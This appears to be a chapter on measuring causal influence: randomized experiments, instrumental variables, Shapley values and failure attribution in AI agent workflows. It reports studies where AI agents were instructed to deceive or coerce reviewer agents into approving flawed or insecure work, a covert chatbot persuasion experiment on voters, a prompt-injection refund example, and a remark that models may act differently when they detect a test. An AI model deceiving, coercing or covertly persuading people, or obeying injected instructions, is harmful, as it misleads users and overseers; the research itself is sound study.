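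The difference matters most for permanent majorities, such as the white voters who always outvote the black minority in Ingham and Kolodny's example. When applied to the actual votes, the recursive measure gives each white voter a score of about 0.75 and each black voter 0. This gap reflects who agrees with the majority, which is luck by Barry's definition. As Ingham and Kolodny point out, a black voter who switched sides would also score about 0.75 if everyone else voted as before. The scores therefore support Abizadeh's view that there is power in numbers less than they seem to.

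## Measuring exercised influence by experiment

An analyst can use a voting rule to calculate what would have happened if somebody had voted differently. No such rule exists when one AI agent argues with another or a chatbot talks to a person, so measuring exercised influence in these cases requires an experiment to establish what would have happened without the argument or conversation.

### Running the experiment

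Suppose a company has one AI agent that writes spending proposals and another that reviews them. The company wants to know how much the approval rate changes when the first agent argues for its proposals instead of just submitting them.

1. Define the outcome before looking at any results. Here it is whether the reviewer approves the proposal.
2. Randomize the behaviour. A coin toss before each run decides whether the proposing agent gets an instruction to argue for approval.
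3. Keep a control group. These runs have the same proposals, the same reviewer and the same number of messages, but no instruction to argue.
4. Repeat the runs. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt each time, so one run of each kind reveals very little. For this reason, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for testing changes to an agent's steps, reruns each change several times and reports the range of outcomes.
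5. Report the difference between the groups and its uncertainty.

Suppose each group has 400 runs, and the reviewer approves 80 proposals in the control group (20%) and 152 in the assigned group (38%). The instruction raises approval by 18 percentage points. If p₁ and p₀ are the two approval rates and each group has n runs, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n] = √[(0.38 × 0.62 + 0.20 × 0.80)/400] = 0.031

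The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 12 to 24 points. With only 50 runs in each group, the interval would be about 1 to 35 points, which is too wide to be much use.

### Being told to influence and trying to

Agents don't always follow instructions. If only 60% of the assigned agents actually argue for their proposals, the 18 points are the effect of giving the instruction, averaged over agents that argued and agents that didn't. This is the right figure for a company deciding whether to use the instruction. A company that wants to know what the arguing itself achieves needs the effect of attempting:

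effect of attempting = effect of the instruction / increase in the attempt rate = 18 / 0.6 = 30 points

The table shows why comparing the control group with only the runs in which the agent argued can be misleading. In this example, agents argue when their proposal is fairly good and don't when it is hopeless.

| Type of run | Approval in control group | Approval in assigned group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
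| Agent would argue if instructed (60%) | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Agent would not argue (40%) | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| All runs | 20% | 38% | 18 points |

The simple comparison gives 60 − 20 = 40 points, which is too high because the control group includes the hopeless proposals. The tester can't remove them, since nobody knows which control agents would have argued if instructed. Dividing 18 by 0.6 gives the correct answer, 30 points, without identifying those agents.

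Economists call this figure a *local average treatment effect*, a term from a paper by Imbens and Angrist (1994). A textbook chapter, *Framework for Instrumental Variables*, lists three assumptions behind it, which apply to the proposals as follows:

- *Independence*: chance alone decides which agents get the instruction.
- *Exclusion*: the instruction affects approval only by making agents argue. If it also made every agent write clearer proposals, and this alone added 5 points in every run, the effect of arguing would be (18 − 5)/0.6, or about 22 points.
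- *Monotonicity*: the instruction doesn't stop any agent from arguing that would otherwise have done so.

The instruction must also change how often agents argue, or the calculation divides by zero. Even when these assumptions hold, the 30 points apply only to agents that argue because of the instruction, and may not apply to agents that refuse.

### Influence between AI agents

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind in five simulated workplaces. In each run, one language model tried to influence another. The researchers instructed it to use persuasion, deception or coercion, but gave the models in the baseline runs no such instruction. Three workplaces had a reviewer, and every proposal contained a good reason to reject it. In the other two, the agents were equals.

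Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played the influencer in the first four workplaces. The targets were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemma 4 31B. Smith and colleagues aimed for 100 runs of each combination of models, scenario and instruction, and collected more than 52,000 usable ones. The research workplace had a slightly different set of models and fewer runs. The table shows the effect of each instruction.

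| Workplace | Outcome | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy review | Reviewer approves a proposal | +16 points | +37 points | −1 point (not significant) |
| Code review | Reviewer approves code with a security flaw | +27 points | +31 points | +14 points |
| Methodology review | Reviewer approves a flawed report | +10 points | +14 points | +9 points |
| Scheduling | Influencer's score, from 0 to 1, for the meeting time | 0.00 | +0.29 | +0.04 |
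| Automated research | Target changes its research direction | +21 points | not tested | not tested |

When there was no instruction to influence, the reviewers approved about 8% of proposals. Results varied widely between models. In the research workplace, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the rate of changed directions by 62 points when the target was another copy of itself, while four of the eight influencers had little or no detectable effect.

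Smith and colleagues also estimated the effect of attempting for the three kinds of review combined. The last column shows a simpler comparison that includes only the runs where the influencer attempted what it was told to do and broke no other rules.

| Instruction | Effect of the instruction | Increase in attempts | Effect of attempting | Comparison of selected runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 19.0 points | 93 points | 20.4 points | 18.0 points |
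| Deception | 31.4 points | 75 points | 41.7 points | 34.3 points |
| Coercion | 5.9 points | 62 points | 9.5 points | 13.1 points |

The two methods roughly agree for persuasion, because nearly every influencer tried to persuade when told to. For coercion, the estimated effect is larger in the selected runs. But only 20% of the runs with the instruction to coerce were selected, compared with 91% of the baseline runs, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

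The exclusion assumption did not fully hold. Even when the influencer made no false claim, reviewers in the deception group approved 18 points more often than in the baseline. One likely reason is that a baseline run ended at the reviewer's first decision, while the other runs continued after a rejection, with up to four messages from each agent, which gave the reviewer more chances to approve. Subtracting this extra approval lowers the effect of an attempt to about 36 points for deception and 6 for coercion. A control group with conversations of the same length would have avoided part of the problem.

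The instructions also did not isolate one kind of influence. The persuasion instruction prohibited false claims, but 57% of those runs contained a false claim. The 19 points therefore measure the effect of telling these models to persuade, not the effect of honest argument.

Counting attempts is difficult too. An AI grader decided whether each influencer had tried to persuade. Human checkers agreed with the grader 75% of the time, but with each other only 58% of the time. Such errors change the estimated effect because the attempt rate is in the denominator. If only 50% of the agents in the spending example had really argued, the effect of arguing would be 18/0.5 = 36 points instead of 30.

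### Ranking the agents in a workflow

When several agents contribute to one answer, a tester may want to know which of them influences it most. The Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker, or CAIR, changes one agent's output at a time. Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025), in *CAIR*, first run the workflow normally on a typical request. A language model then replaces one agent's output with a valid response that is as different as possible from the original. The remaining agents continue from there, and the procedure repeats for each agent that took part. Each agent's score is

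score = 0.6 × (F − r × A) + 0.4 × W

F measures how much the meaning of the final answer changed, and A measures how much the agent's own output changed. The variable r is the share of the workflow still to run, including the agent itself. W measures how much the list of agents that took part, or their order, changed.

For example, suppose the second of four agents' output changes by 0.4, the final answer changes by 0.5, and the same agents act in the same order. The score is 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.75 × 0.4) = 0.12. If the fourth agent produced the same changes, r would be 0.25 and its score would be 0.24. The later agent's score is twice as high even though both agents changed the final answer equally. That adjustment may help compare agents at different stages, but someone measuring influence should also report F on its own.

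The replacement output is deliberately extreme, so the score is closer to a measure of an agent's capacity to influence the outcome than of the influence it exercised. An agent that always gives the obvious answer could score highly because an unusual answer from it would have changed the outcome greatly.

Giloni and colleagues generated 30 workflows, with 230 different functions in total, to test CAIR. In ten workflows the agents worked in a fixed sequence, in ten a central agent chose which agent acted next, and in ten a router sent each request down one of several paths. The table compares CAIR with eigenvector centrality, a measure that ranks agents only by their connections.

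| Agreement with the reference ranking | CAIR | Eigenvector centrality | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same top agent | 76% | 49% | 16% |
| Same top two agents, in either order | 81% | 19% | 6% |
| Same complete ranking | 29% | 9% | 0.3% |

CAIR did less well on fixed sequences, where it picked the same top agent as the reference ranking 35% of the time, compared with 48% for eigenvector centrality. The bigger problem is that the reference ranking is itself an estimate, because nobody knew each agent's true influence. Giloni and colleagues recorded 150 runs per function, trained a model to predict the final answer from the agents' contributions, and calculated which contributions mattered most to its predictions. The 76% therefore measures agreement between two estimates, one based on observation instead of intervention.

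In *IF-MAP*, Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026) ranked agents by rewriting each one's prompt in up to ten ways and measuring how strongly the whole system's error rate responded. They then tested the ranking by improving each agent's prompt in turn to see which improvement helped most. Across six workflows, the average rank correlation between the predicted and actual order was 0.74. Improving the top-ranked agent raised performance by 3.8 points on average, compared with 1.9 for an agent picked at random. This evidence is more convincing, but it concerns which agent is most worth improving, and that may not be the most influential one, since an influential agent may already work perfectly.

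### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Experiments on people can also separate reaching somebody from influencing them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided these people into three groups for another eight weeks:

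- The covert group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- The control group had an unmodified chatbot.
- The third group also had an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

Velez and colleagues counted how many people supported a payment of $1,500 a month. Covert persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% interval: −1.6 to 3.7), and the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points (interval: 17 to 25). On a more sensitive three-question scale, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

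One reason for the difference is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the topic in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. Mentions were this rare even though, partway through the experiment, the researchers gave all groups an economics news story and suggested economic topics for discussion.

But low exposure explains only part of the difference. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one conversation containing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. The effect on those people was therefore about 0.034/0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

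Exposure is a poor substitute for a measured change in opinion. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in more than 3,000 conversations, while only about 500 people had the open conversation. Ranking the two campaigns by number of conversations would have put them in the wrong order. The covert mentions were also shorter, with a median of 54 words naming the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

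The models were capable of persuasion, even though their covert effect was small. In a separate experiment by Velez and colleagues, single conversations with the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, shifted views of basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations. These experiments guarantee a conversation, so they measure how persuasive AI is once it has someone's attention, but not how often it gets that attention.

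### Errors that distort the result

Even a randomized experiment can mislead if the treatment also changes the control group's results. Suppose the company's reviewer has a fixed budget and can approve only 29% of proposals. When half the agents are instructed to argue, their approval rate rises to 38% and everyone else's falls to 20%. The measured effect is 18 points, but the arguing agents have gained only 9 points, and the others have lost 9. If every agent argued, nobody would gain anything. The tester can detect this by also measuring approval in a period when no agent is instructed to argue.

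Runs can affect one another through anything they share. If the reviewer keeps notes, an argument that persuades it in one run could raise its approval rate in the next. Suppose this raises the control group's rate from 20% to 26% while the assigned group stays at 38%. The measured effect then falls from 18 points to 12. The tester should restore the reviewer's memory, files and accounts to the same state before each run. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) warns that a text record may not be enough to restore that state, because actions can be irreversible and outside services can change. When the reviewers are people, they might discuss the chatbot with each other, so a tester can assign everyone in an office to the same group.

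Short experiments can overstate lasting influence. Velez and colleagues measured the 21-point shift immediately after the open conversation, then cancelled a follow-up survey because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the shift lasted. In an earlier test on the same platform, conversations that favoured social media changed views by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. Short experiments can also miss influence that grows, as with Oberman's adviser, whose messages gradually build reliance.

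A model that simulates a human reviewer may not respond as a person would, and models also respond differently from each other. In the privacy reviews that Smith and colleagues selected for comparison, deception by GPT-5.4 raised approval by 88 points when the target was GPT-5.4 Mini but lowered it by 17 when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither figure is a reasonable estimate of the effect on a human privacy officer. Models may also behave differently if they detect that they are in a test, and this experiment did not control for that.

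Replayed conversations can also mislead. Before their experiment began, Velez and colleagues tested the covert instructions on 100 opening messages from real users. The chatbot brought up basic income in 23% to 30% of cases, compared with 3.4% in actual use. Participants had earlier received tasks such as researching economic data, which may have created more opportunities to mention it than their later conversations did.

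A result near zero is especially easy to misread as a lack of capacity. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's persuasive success in studies has not carried over to the real world. The covert experiment supports this for one kind of campaign. The absence of visible effects elsewhere is weaker evidence, because a one-point shift would be hard to notice without a control group.

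The experiment by Smith and colleagues shows three other ways to get a small or zero effect:

- *Too few runs.* For one pair of models in one workplace, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least 13 to 25 points, depending on the workplace. An effect of 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed.
- *No attempt.* In the reviews, each pair with a Claude influencer had 600 runs with the coercion instruction, and the influencer expressed a threat in at most two of them. These runs can't show what would happen if it did.
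- *Effects that cancel out.* In the scheduling workplace, persuasion raised the share of meetings at the influencer's preferred time from 3% to 36%. But 35% of negotiations ended without a meeting, so the average score hardly changed.

To show that an agent lacks influence even when it tries, a tester has to give it a real opportunity, confirm that it tried, and collect enough runs to rule out any effect large enough to matter.

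## Dividing an outcome among the parts of a decision system

A randomized experiment works well when the tester changes one thing, such as an instruction to argue for a proposal, but organisations often change several things at once. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to decide refund requests, and 60% of its decisions are correct. Over one weekend, the firm introduces a new model, a new prompt and a new rule about which refunds need a person's approval. The next month, 80% of decisions are correct. The firm can't tell from these two percentages how much of the 20-point increase came from the model.

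The firm's records can't answer this. If m, p and r are the gains from the model, the prompt and the rule, the records give one equation with three unknowns:

m + p + r = 20

The model could account for all 20 points, for none, or for 30 if the other two changes together lowered the result by 10. A longer record wouldn't help separate the three effects, because on every day the parts were either all old or all new. Even this equation assumes that the gains add up and that nothing else changed that weekend.

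The model, prompt and approval rule form a *bundled decision system*, a decision-maker whose beliefs, goals, tools and procedures together produce the outcome. Finding out what each part does requires running the combinations of model, prompt and rule that the firm did not run.

### Testing all eight combinations

A *factorial experiment* tests every combination of the parts. Three parts that can each be old or new make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and the firm assigns each refund request to one of them at random. Suppose these are the results:

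| Model | Prompt | Rule | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | old | 60% |
| new | old | old | 62% |
| old | new | old | 58% |
| old | old | new | 64% |
| new | new | old | 76% |
| new | old | new | 66% |
| old | new | new | 62% |
| new | new | new | 80% |

The new rule adds 4 points whatever the other parts are. The new model adds 2 points with the old prompt and 18 with the new one. The new prompt subtracts 2 points with the old model and adds 14 with the new one, perhaps because somebody wrote it for the new model. Statisticians call this dependence of one part's effect on another part an *interaction*, and its size here is 18 − 2 = 16 points.

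Because of the interaction, simpler tests give very different answers:

| Test | Model | Prompt | Rule | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one new part to the old system | 2 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| Remove one new part from the new system | 18 | 14 | 4 | 36 |
| Average over all settings of the other parts | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |

An engineer who tried each part alone before the change would have rejected the prompt, and an auditor who removed each part afterwards would have credited the three parts with nearly twice the real gain.

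With 400 requests per combination, each average in the last row compares 1,600 requests with 1,600 others and has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The standard error of the interaction is twice as large, so an experiment can measure each part's effect precisely and still fail to detect an interaction between the parts.

Each added part doubles the number of combinations, so ten parts make 1,024. Testers often run only a fraction of them, but then an interaction between some parts can look like the effect of another part. Suppose the firm tests only the four combinations with one or three new parts, which score 62, 58, 64 and 80. The rule's apparent effect is (64 + 80)/2 − (62 + 58)/2 = 12 points, although its true effect is 4. The estimate is too high because, in these four combinations, the model and prompt are both old or both new exactly when the rule is new, so the effect of their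 interaction is counted as part of the rule's effect.

### Why shares may not exist

The firm's director may still want to know what percentage of the gain is due to the model. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974) that questions like this sometimes have no answer. If two men both lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't say how much of the wall is due to each.

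Lewontin criticized attempts to say how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. Researchers made these estimates with *analysis of variance*, which splits the variation in a set of results into portions for each factor. He pointed out that the portions depend on which cases are in the set.

For example, suppose the firm has many branches, all with the old rule. Their results depend only on the model and prompt, exactly as in the table of eight combinations, and each branch chooses the two independently. The split then depends on how many branches have adopted each part:

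| Branches with new model | Branches with new prompt | Variation due to model | Due to prompt | Due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| 50% | 90% | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| 90% | 50% | 17% | 72% | 11% |

The model and the prompt work in the same way in every row, but the model seems to matter most in the second row and the prompt in the third. When nearly every branch has the new prompt, the prompt can't account for much of the difference between branches. The percentages describe this set of branches, so they would be a poor guide for a firm with a different mix.

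We can still assign some shares despite Lewontin's argument. The rule adds 4 points in every combination, so we can fairly credit it with 4 of the 20 points. The other 16 come from having the new model and the new prompt together, and no experiment can determine how many of them belong to each.

### What a Shapley value adds

The Shapley value divides those 16 points anyway. Like the Shapley–Shubik index for voters, it averages each part's marginal contribution over every order in which they can be added. The model adds 2 points in the half of the orders where it comes before the prompt and 18 in the other half, so its value is 10. The prompt's value is (−2 + 14)/2 = 6, and the rule's is 4. The values always add up to the total gain, because every order starts with the old system and ends with the new one.

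Here the Shapley values equal the averages from the factorial experiment, because the parts interact only in pairs. If the 20 points appeared only when all three parts were new, each part's average effect would be 5 points, and the three effects would add up to 15. The Shapley values would be 6⅔ each and still add up to 20.

The shares of a fixed sum, such as a bonus for the three teams involved, must add up to that sum. It also seems fair to give interchangeable parts equal shares and to give nothing to a part that never changes the result. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these requirements and also makes each part's share of two combined gains equal the sum of its shares of the separate gains.

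But giving every order equal weight is a fairness convention, and the shares contain less causal information than the eight results. Suppose that in a second firm the model adds 10 points, the prompt 6 and the rule 4 in every combination. Its Shapley values are the same as the first firm's, but installing the new model alone would gain it 10 points, while the first firm would gain only 2.

The shares also depend on how the analyst counts the parts. If a gain requires both the model and the prompt, each gets half. If the firm splits the prompt into two files and the gain requires both files and the model, each of the three parts gets a third, and the prompt's total rises to two-thirds. Shapley values are reasonable for dividing a bonus, but a manager deciding which part to keep should look at the results for each combination of parts.

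### Redrawing one step of an agent's run

The parts of a decision system can also be successive steps. The June 2026 paper *Causal Agent Replay* presents a method for finding the step that caused an AI agent's failure. In its main example, a customer's message contains an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out the earlier decision, though it seems the obvious cause.

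The method treats the run as a causal model. At each step, the agent has its instructions, its tools and the conversation so far. It draws an action from its policy, which is partly random, and receives a result. A score from 0 to 1 rates the final outcome. The basic intervention is to *redraw* a step:

1. Keep all the actions before the step as they were.
2. Ask the same model to choose again at that step.
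3. Let the agent continue to the end, making new choices at every later step.
4. Repeat this many times and count the failures.

A tester can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation or switch to another model.

Suppose the agent gives in to this kind of message 30% of the time, and the later steps simply follow from its decision.

| Step redrawn | Chance of a wrong refund | Reduction from the original run |
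|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 30% | 70 points |
| Decide to refund | 30% | 70 points |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Redrawing the order lookup has the same effect as redrawing the decision, even though the lookup was not at fault. The rerun continues from the lookup, which is the first step, so the agent decides again. The paper therefore chooses the *latest* step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which it calls the point of commitment. Here, that is the decision to refund. In an artificial three-step run where the middle step was the true cause, the method identified that step.

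The method can miss a consistent flaw. If the agent always obeys such messages, redrawing the decision produces a wrong refund every time, so no step shows any effect. Forcing the agent to refuse, or deleting the instruction from the message, would reveal the cause. Effective empowerment fails in the same way for a manager who always turns the dial up.

Choosing the latest step also makes the method sensitive to chance. If ten harmless later steps each have a 5% chance of appearing to have an effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one will, which leads the method to select the wrong step.

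### Two steps that fail only together

In a second artificial test, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and a third step has no effect. The paper's figures imply that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The chance of failure is 1 if both original mistakes are kept, 0.3 if one is kept and the other step is redrawn, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if both steps are redrawn. Together, the two mistakes raise the chance of failure from 0.09 to 1, an increase of 0.91.

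| Calculation | First step | Second step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of each mistake when the other stays | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Effect of each mistake when the other is redrawn | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 |
| Shapley value estimated from reruns | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.91, including the third step |

If redrawn steps never went wrong, the first row would be 1 and 1, double-counting the failure as with the manager's approval and the program's request for heat. The second row would be 0 and 0, attributing none of the failure. The Shapley value is the average of the two rows.

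Making either step completely reliable would prevent this failure every time. The Shapley value of 0.45 is lower than the benefit of fixing one step because it splits the credit for a repair that either step could provide alone.

### Naming the failing step from a log

Reruns are expensive, so developers often use a language model to identify the step that caused a failure from the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to test how well this works. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems of AI agents. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but no method identified the right step more than 14.2% of the time.

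Some of that accuracy could come from guessing, because the benchmark's 126 algorithm-generated logs average only about nine steps. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that always naming the first step is right 16% of the time in nearly the same set of logs.

Judges have improved a great deal since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported the best result found for the whole benchmark, 52.7%, in October. Its method uses a language model to map which steps relied on which earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps forward to see whether their errors reached the final answer. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong count. The method correctly attributed the error to step 16, because the table was right.

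A newer method, *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), may be slightly better. It beat the strongest of the methods rerun for comparison by about two to three percentage points, with at least 66% less text for the models to process. The comparison did not include DeFA.

Attributing a failure to the right step remains difficult in long logs. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) identified the right step in 55.2% of the algorithm-generated logs but only 29.3% of the 58 logs from a hand-built system, where logs average about 52 steps. Jin and colleagues identified it in 33.3% of the logs from the hand-built system.

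Accuracy also depends on the model. In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly asked five large models to name the step, and accuracy ranged from 3% to 22% across the two kinds of log. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked the same kind of question, apparently using about half of the benchmark. Accuracy reached 52% on algorithm-generated logs with GPT-5.6 Terra and 39% on hand-built logs with Opus 4.8.

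All these scores measure agreement with the experts' labels. The experts also worked by reading logs, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They called an error *decisive* if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and chose the earliest such error if there were several. This definition assumes that later actions adjust "to ensure correctness", so an early mistake can look decisive because the imagined correction repairs later mistakes too. Similarly, redrawing a harmless early step gives the agent a second chance at the important one.

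When a failure occurs only if two steps both go wrong, the benchmark's rule blames the first step, the point of commitment is the second, and the Shapley value divides the blame equally. All three answers follow from the same causal facts, so a judge could understand the failure perfectly and still be marked wrong for the step it chose. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with a benchmark of 289 expert-labelled cases that allows for several perspectives on the same failure.

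Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by planting an error themselves. On Who&When Pro, a benchmark built this way, Deng and colleagues found the right step in up to 80.3% of 300 runs, and Jin and colleagues reached 91.4% after training on other runs from the same benchmark. These cases are probably easier, because each run has a single planted error rather than the combinations of mistakes that make blame hard to assign. Leftover records can also reveal which step contains the planted error. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) found that this happened in 636 of 811 runs from one system, and they removed those records before testing.

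### When agents respond to each other

Responsibility is harder to assign when one agent's action depends on another's. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) examine this problem in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, using a model where several agents act over time and each sees only part of the state. They start from the *but-for test*, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. An extension by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl lets the analyst hold some other events fixed as they actually happened when applying this test.

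In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin, who will poison the coffee only if he sees the antidote go in, then adds the poison, and the victim survives. Without the antidote there would have been no poison and the victim would still have survived, so the antidote fails the but-for test. But if the analyst keeps the poison and removes the antidote, the victim dies, so the extended definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival. That seems wrong, because the victim was never in danger.

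The refund system could have the same problem. Suppose the agent skips its usual check whenever it knows that a human reviewer will look at its decision. If a tester keeps the unchecked decision and removes the reviewer, the reviewer seems to have prevented an error. If the tester removes the reviewer before the agent starts, the agent does its own check and the reviewer makes no difference. The first test measures the reviewer's effect on this decision. The second measures the effect of having a reviewer at all, which is what a firm needs to know when deciding whether to keep the reviewer.

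Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that accounts for what each agent knew when it acted. They compared it with the older definitions in simulations of a card game. Correcting for the problems they had identified changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

They also require that an agent can't reduce its responsibility by making more mistakes. A rule that divided 1 by the number of actions that had to change would fail, because an agent with one fatal mistake would score 1, while an agent with three mistakes that all needed correcting would score 1/3.

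Chance limits what we can know about how a particular run would have gone with a different choice. Suppose a payment service fails half the time with either of two request formats, and it failed today with format A. If the failures depend only on the service, format B would also have failed today. If each format succeeds or fails independently, B would have had a 50% chance of working. In both cases, each format would fail half the time over many new runs, so we can't use reruns to determine which description is right.

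### Restoring the run and choosing a replacement

The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* ranks rerunning a changed step as stronger evidence than tracing how information passed between steps. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) agree that claims about why an agent failed need reruns, and they measured how closely restored runs match the original. They also note that *Causal Agent Replay* has been validated only on two artificial models.

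Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state five times and let a fixed policy continue. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the current position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed. Saving it too removed the differences.

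A tester who only compared copies with each other would have missed the problem, so the tester should also compare an unchanged rerun with the original. This experiment didn't involve a language model, and the final grades were the same either way, so we don't know how often such differences would lead a tester to blame the wrong step.

If the refund agent uses real tools, every rerun could pay the customer again, so *Causal Agent Replay* uses simulated ones. Editing only the text that the agent reads can also leave earlier damage in place. If the agent deleted a file at step 3, removing the deletion from its history doesn't restore the file. To measure the full effect of the deletion, the tester has to restart from a point before step 3.

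Computing Shapley values takes even more reruns, because a run with 20 steps has more than a million possible sets of steps to keep. *Causal Agent Replay* samples random orders of the steps instead, but 100 orders with 20 reruns for each set would still take about 42,000 reruns.

Finally, the tester has to decide what replaces a part they remove. Under the old rule, the firm's new model makes 76% of decisions correctly with the new prompt and 62% with the old one, so the new prompt adds 14 points. If the model scored 50% with no prompt, the new prompt would add 26 points.

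The number of replacements tried can also change whether a step is held responsible. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model write several corrections for a step, and holds the step responsible if at least one of them turns the failure into a success. Suppose each correction to a harmless step independently has a 10% chance of rescuing the run by luck. The method would then blame that step 10% of the time with one correction and about 65% of the time with ten. Reporting the share of corrections that succeed, and comparing it with the success rate of reruns that change nothing, would avoid this problem.

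## Testing whether a particular belief changed the outcome

The firm with the refund system can restore its old prompt and compare the results, because the prompt is a separate file, but a belief is harder to remove. Here, a *belief* is any information in an agent about what the world is like, true or false, that could guide its choices. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays a customer and writes in its log that the courier lost the parcel. A manager might conclude that this false belief caused the payment, but the agent might have paid anyway because the customer kept complaining.

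### Why beliefs are harder to credit than physical parts

A belief changes nothing outside the agent unless the agent also has a goal and the means to act. A manager who believes that tomorrow will be cold turns up the heating only if they want a warm room, and the room gets warmer only if the dial works. If the dial is broken, neither a correct forecast nor a mistaken belief that they control the heating affects the temperature. Physical parts also depend on each other, but an engineer can usually replace a boiler without altering the thermostat.

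Changing one belief usually changes others. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, describe a man called Henry who learns that his car keys are in the refrigerator. He may then conclude that they are not in the ignition or his jacket. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, adds that if Henry forgets he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that nobody can reach him by phone. If he then stays in to wait for a call, we can't separate the effects of losing each belief.

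People and organizations also adopt beliefs in packages. Washington Monthly's *Remembering Philip Converse* (2015) quotes the political scientist's 1964 claim that ideas spread as "packages" that people come to see as "natural" wholes. If nearly everyone who accepts a party's view on taxes also accepts its view on crime, voting records can't show which view won the votes. A retailer might accept a consultant's claim that slow refunds drive customers away, adopt the consultant's one-day refund target and hire more staff, all at the same time. If more customers then stay, the retailer still doesn't know whether the claim was true.

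### When a more accurate belief helps

Suppose a manager must decide each evening whether to heat the office overnight. On cold mornings the room is comfortable only with the heat on, and on mild mornings only with it off. In fact, 80% of mornings are cold. The manager switches the heat on if they think the chance of a cold morning is above 50%.

| Change in the manager's estimate | Change in the setting | Comfortable mornings before | Comfortable mornings after |
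|---|---|---|---|
| From 60% to 80% | None, on both times | 80% | 80% |
| From 45% to 55% | From off to on | 20% | 80% |
| From 45% to 80%, with a broken boiler | From off to on | 20% | 20% |

The first change makes the estimate exactly right but adds nothing, because the manager would have switched the heat on anyway. The second improves the estimate less, leaving it 25 points too low, but adds 60 points because it changes the action. In the third row, changing the action has no effect on the room.

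A manager who always leaves the heat on gets comfortable mornings 80% of the time, and a perfect daily forecast would raise that to 100%. The gain comes entirely from the one morning in five that is mild, when the forecast leads the manager to switch the heat off. On the other four, the forecast tells the manager more about the weather but doesn't change the decision to leave the heat on.

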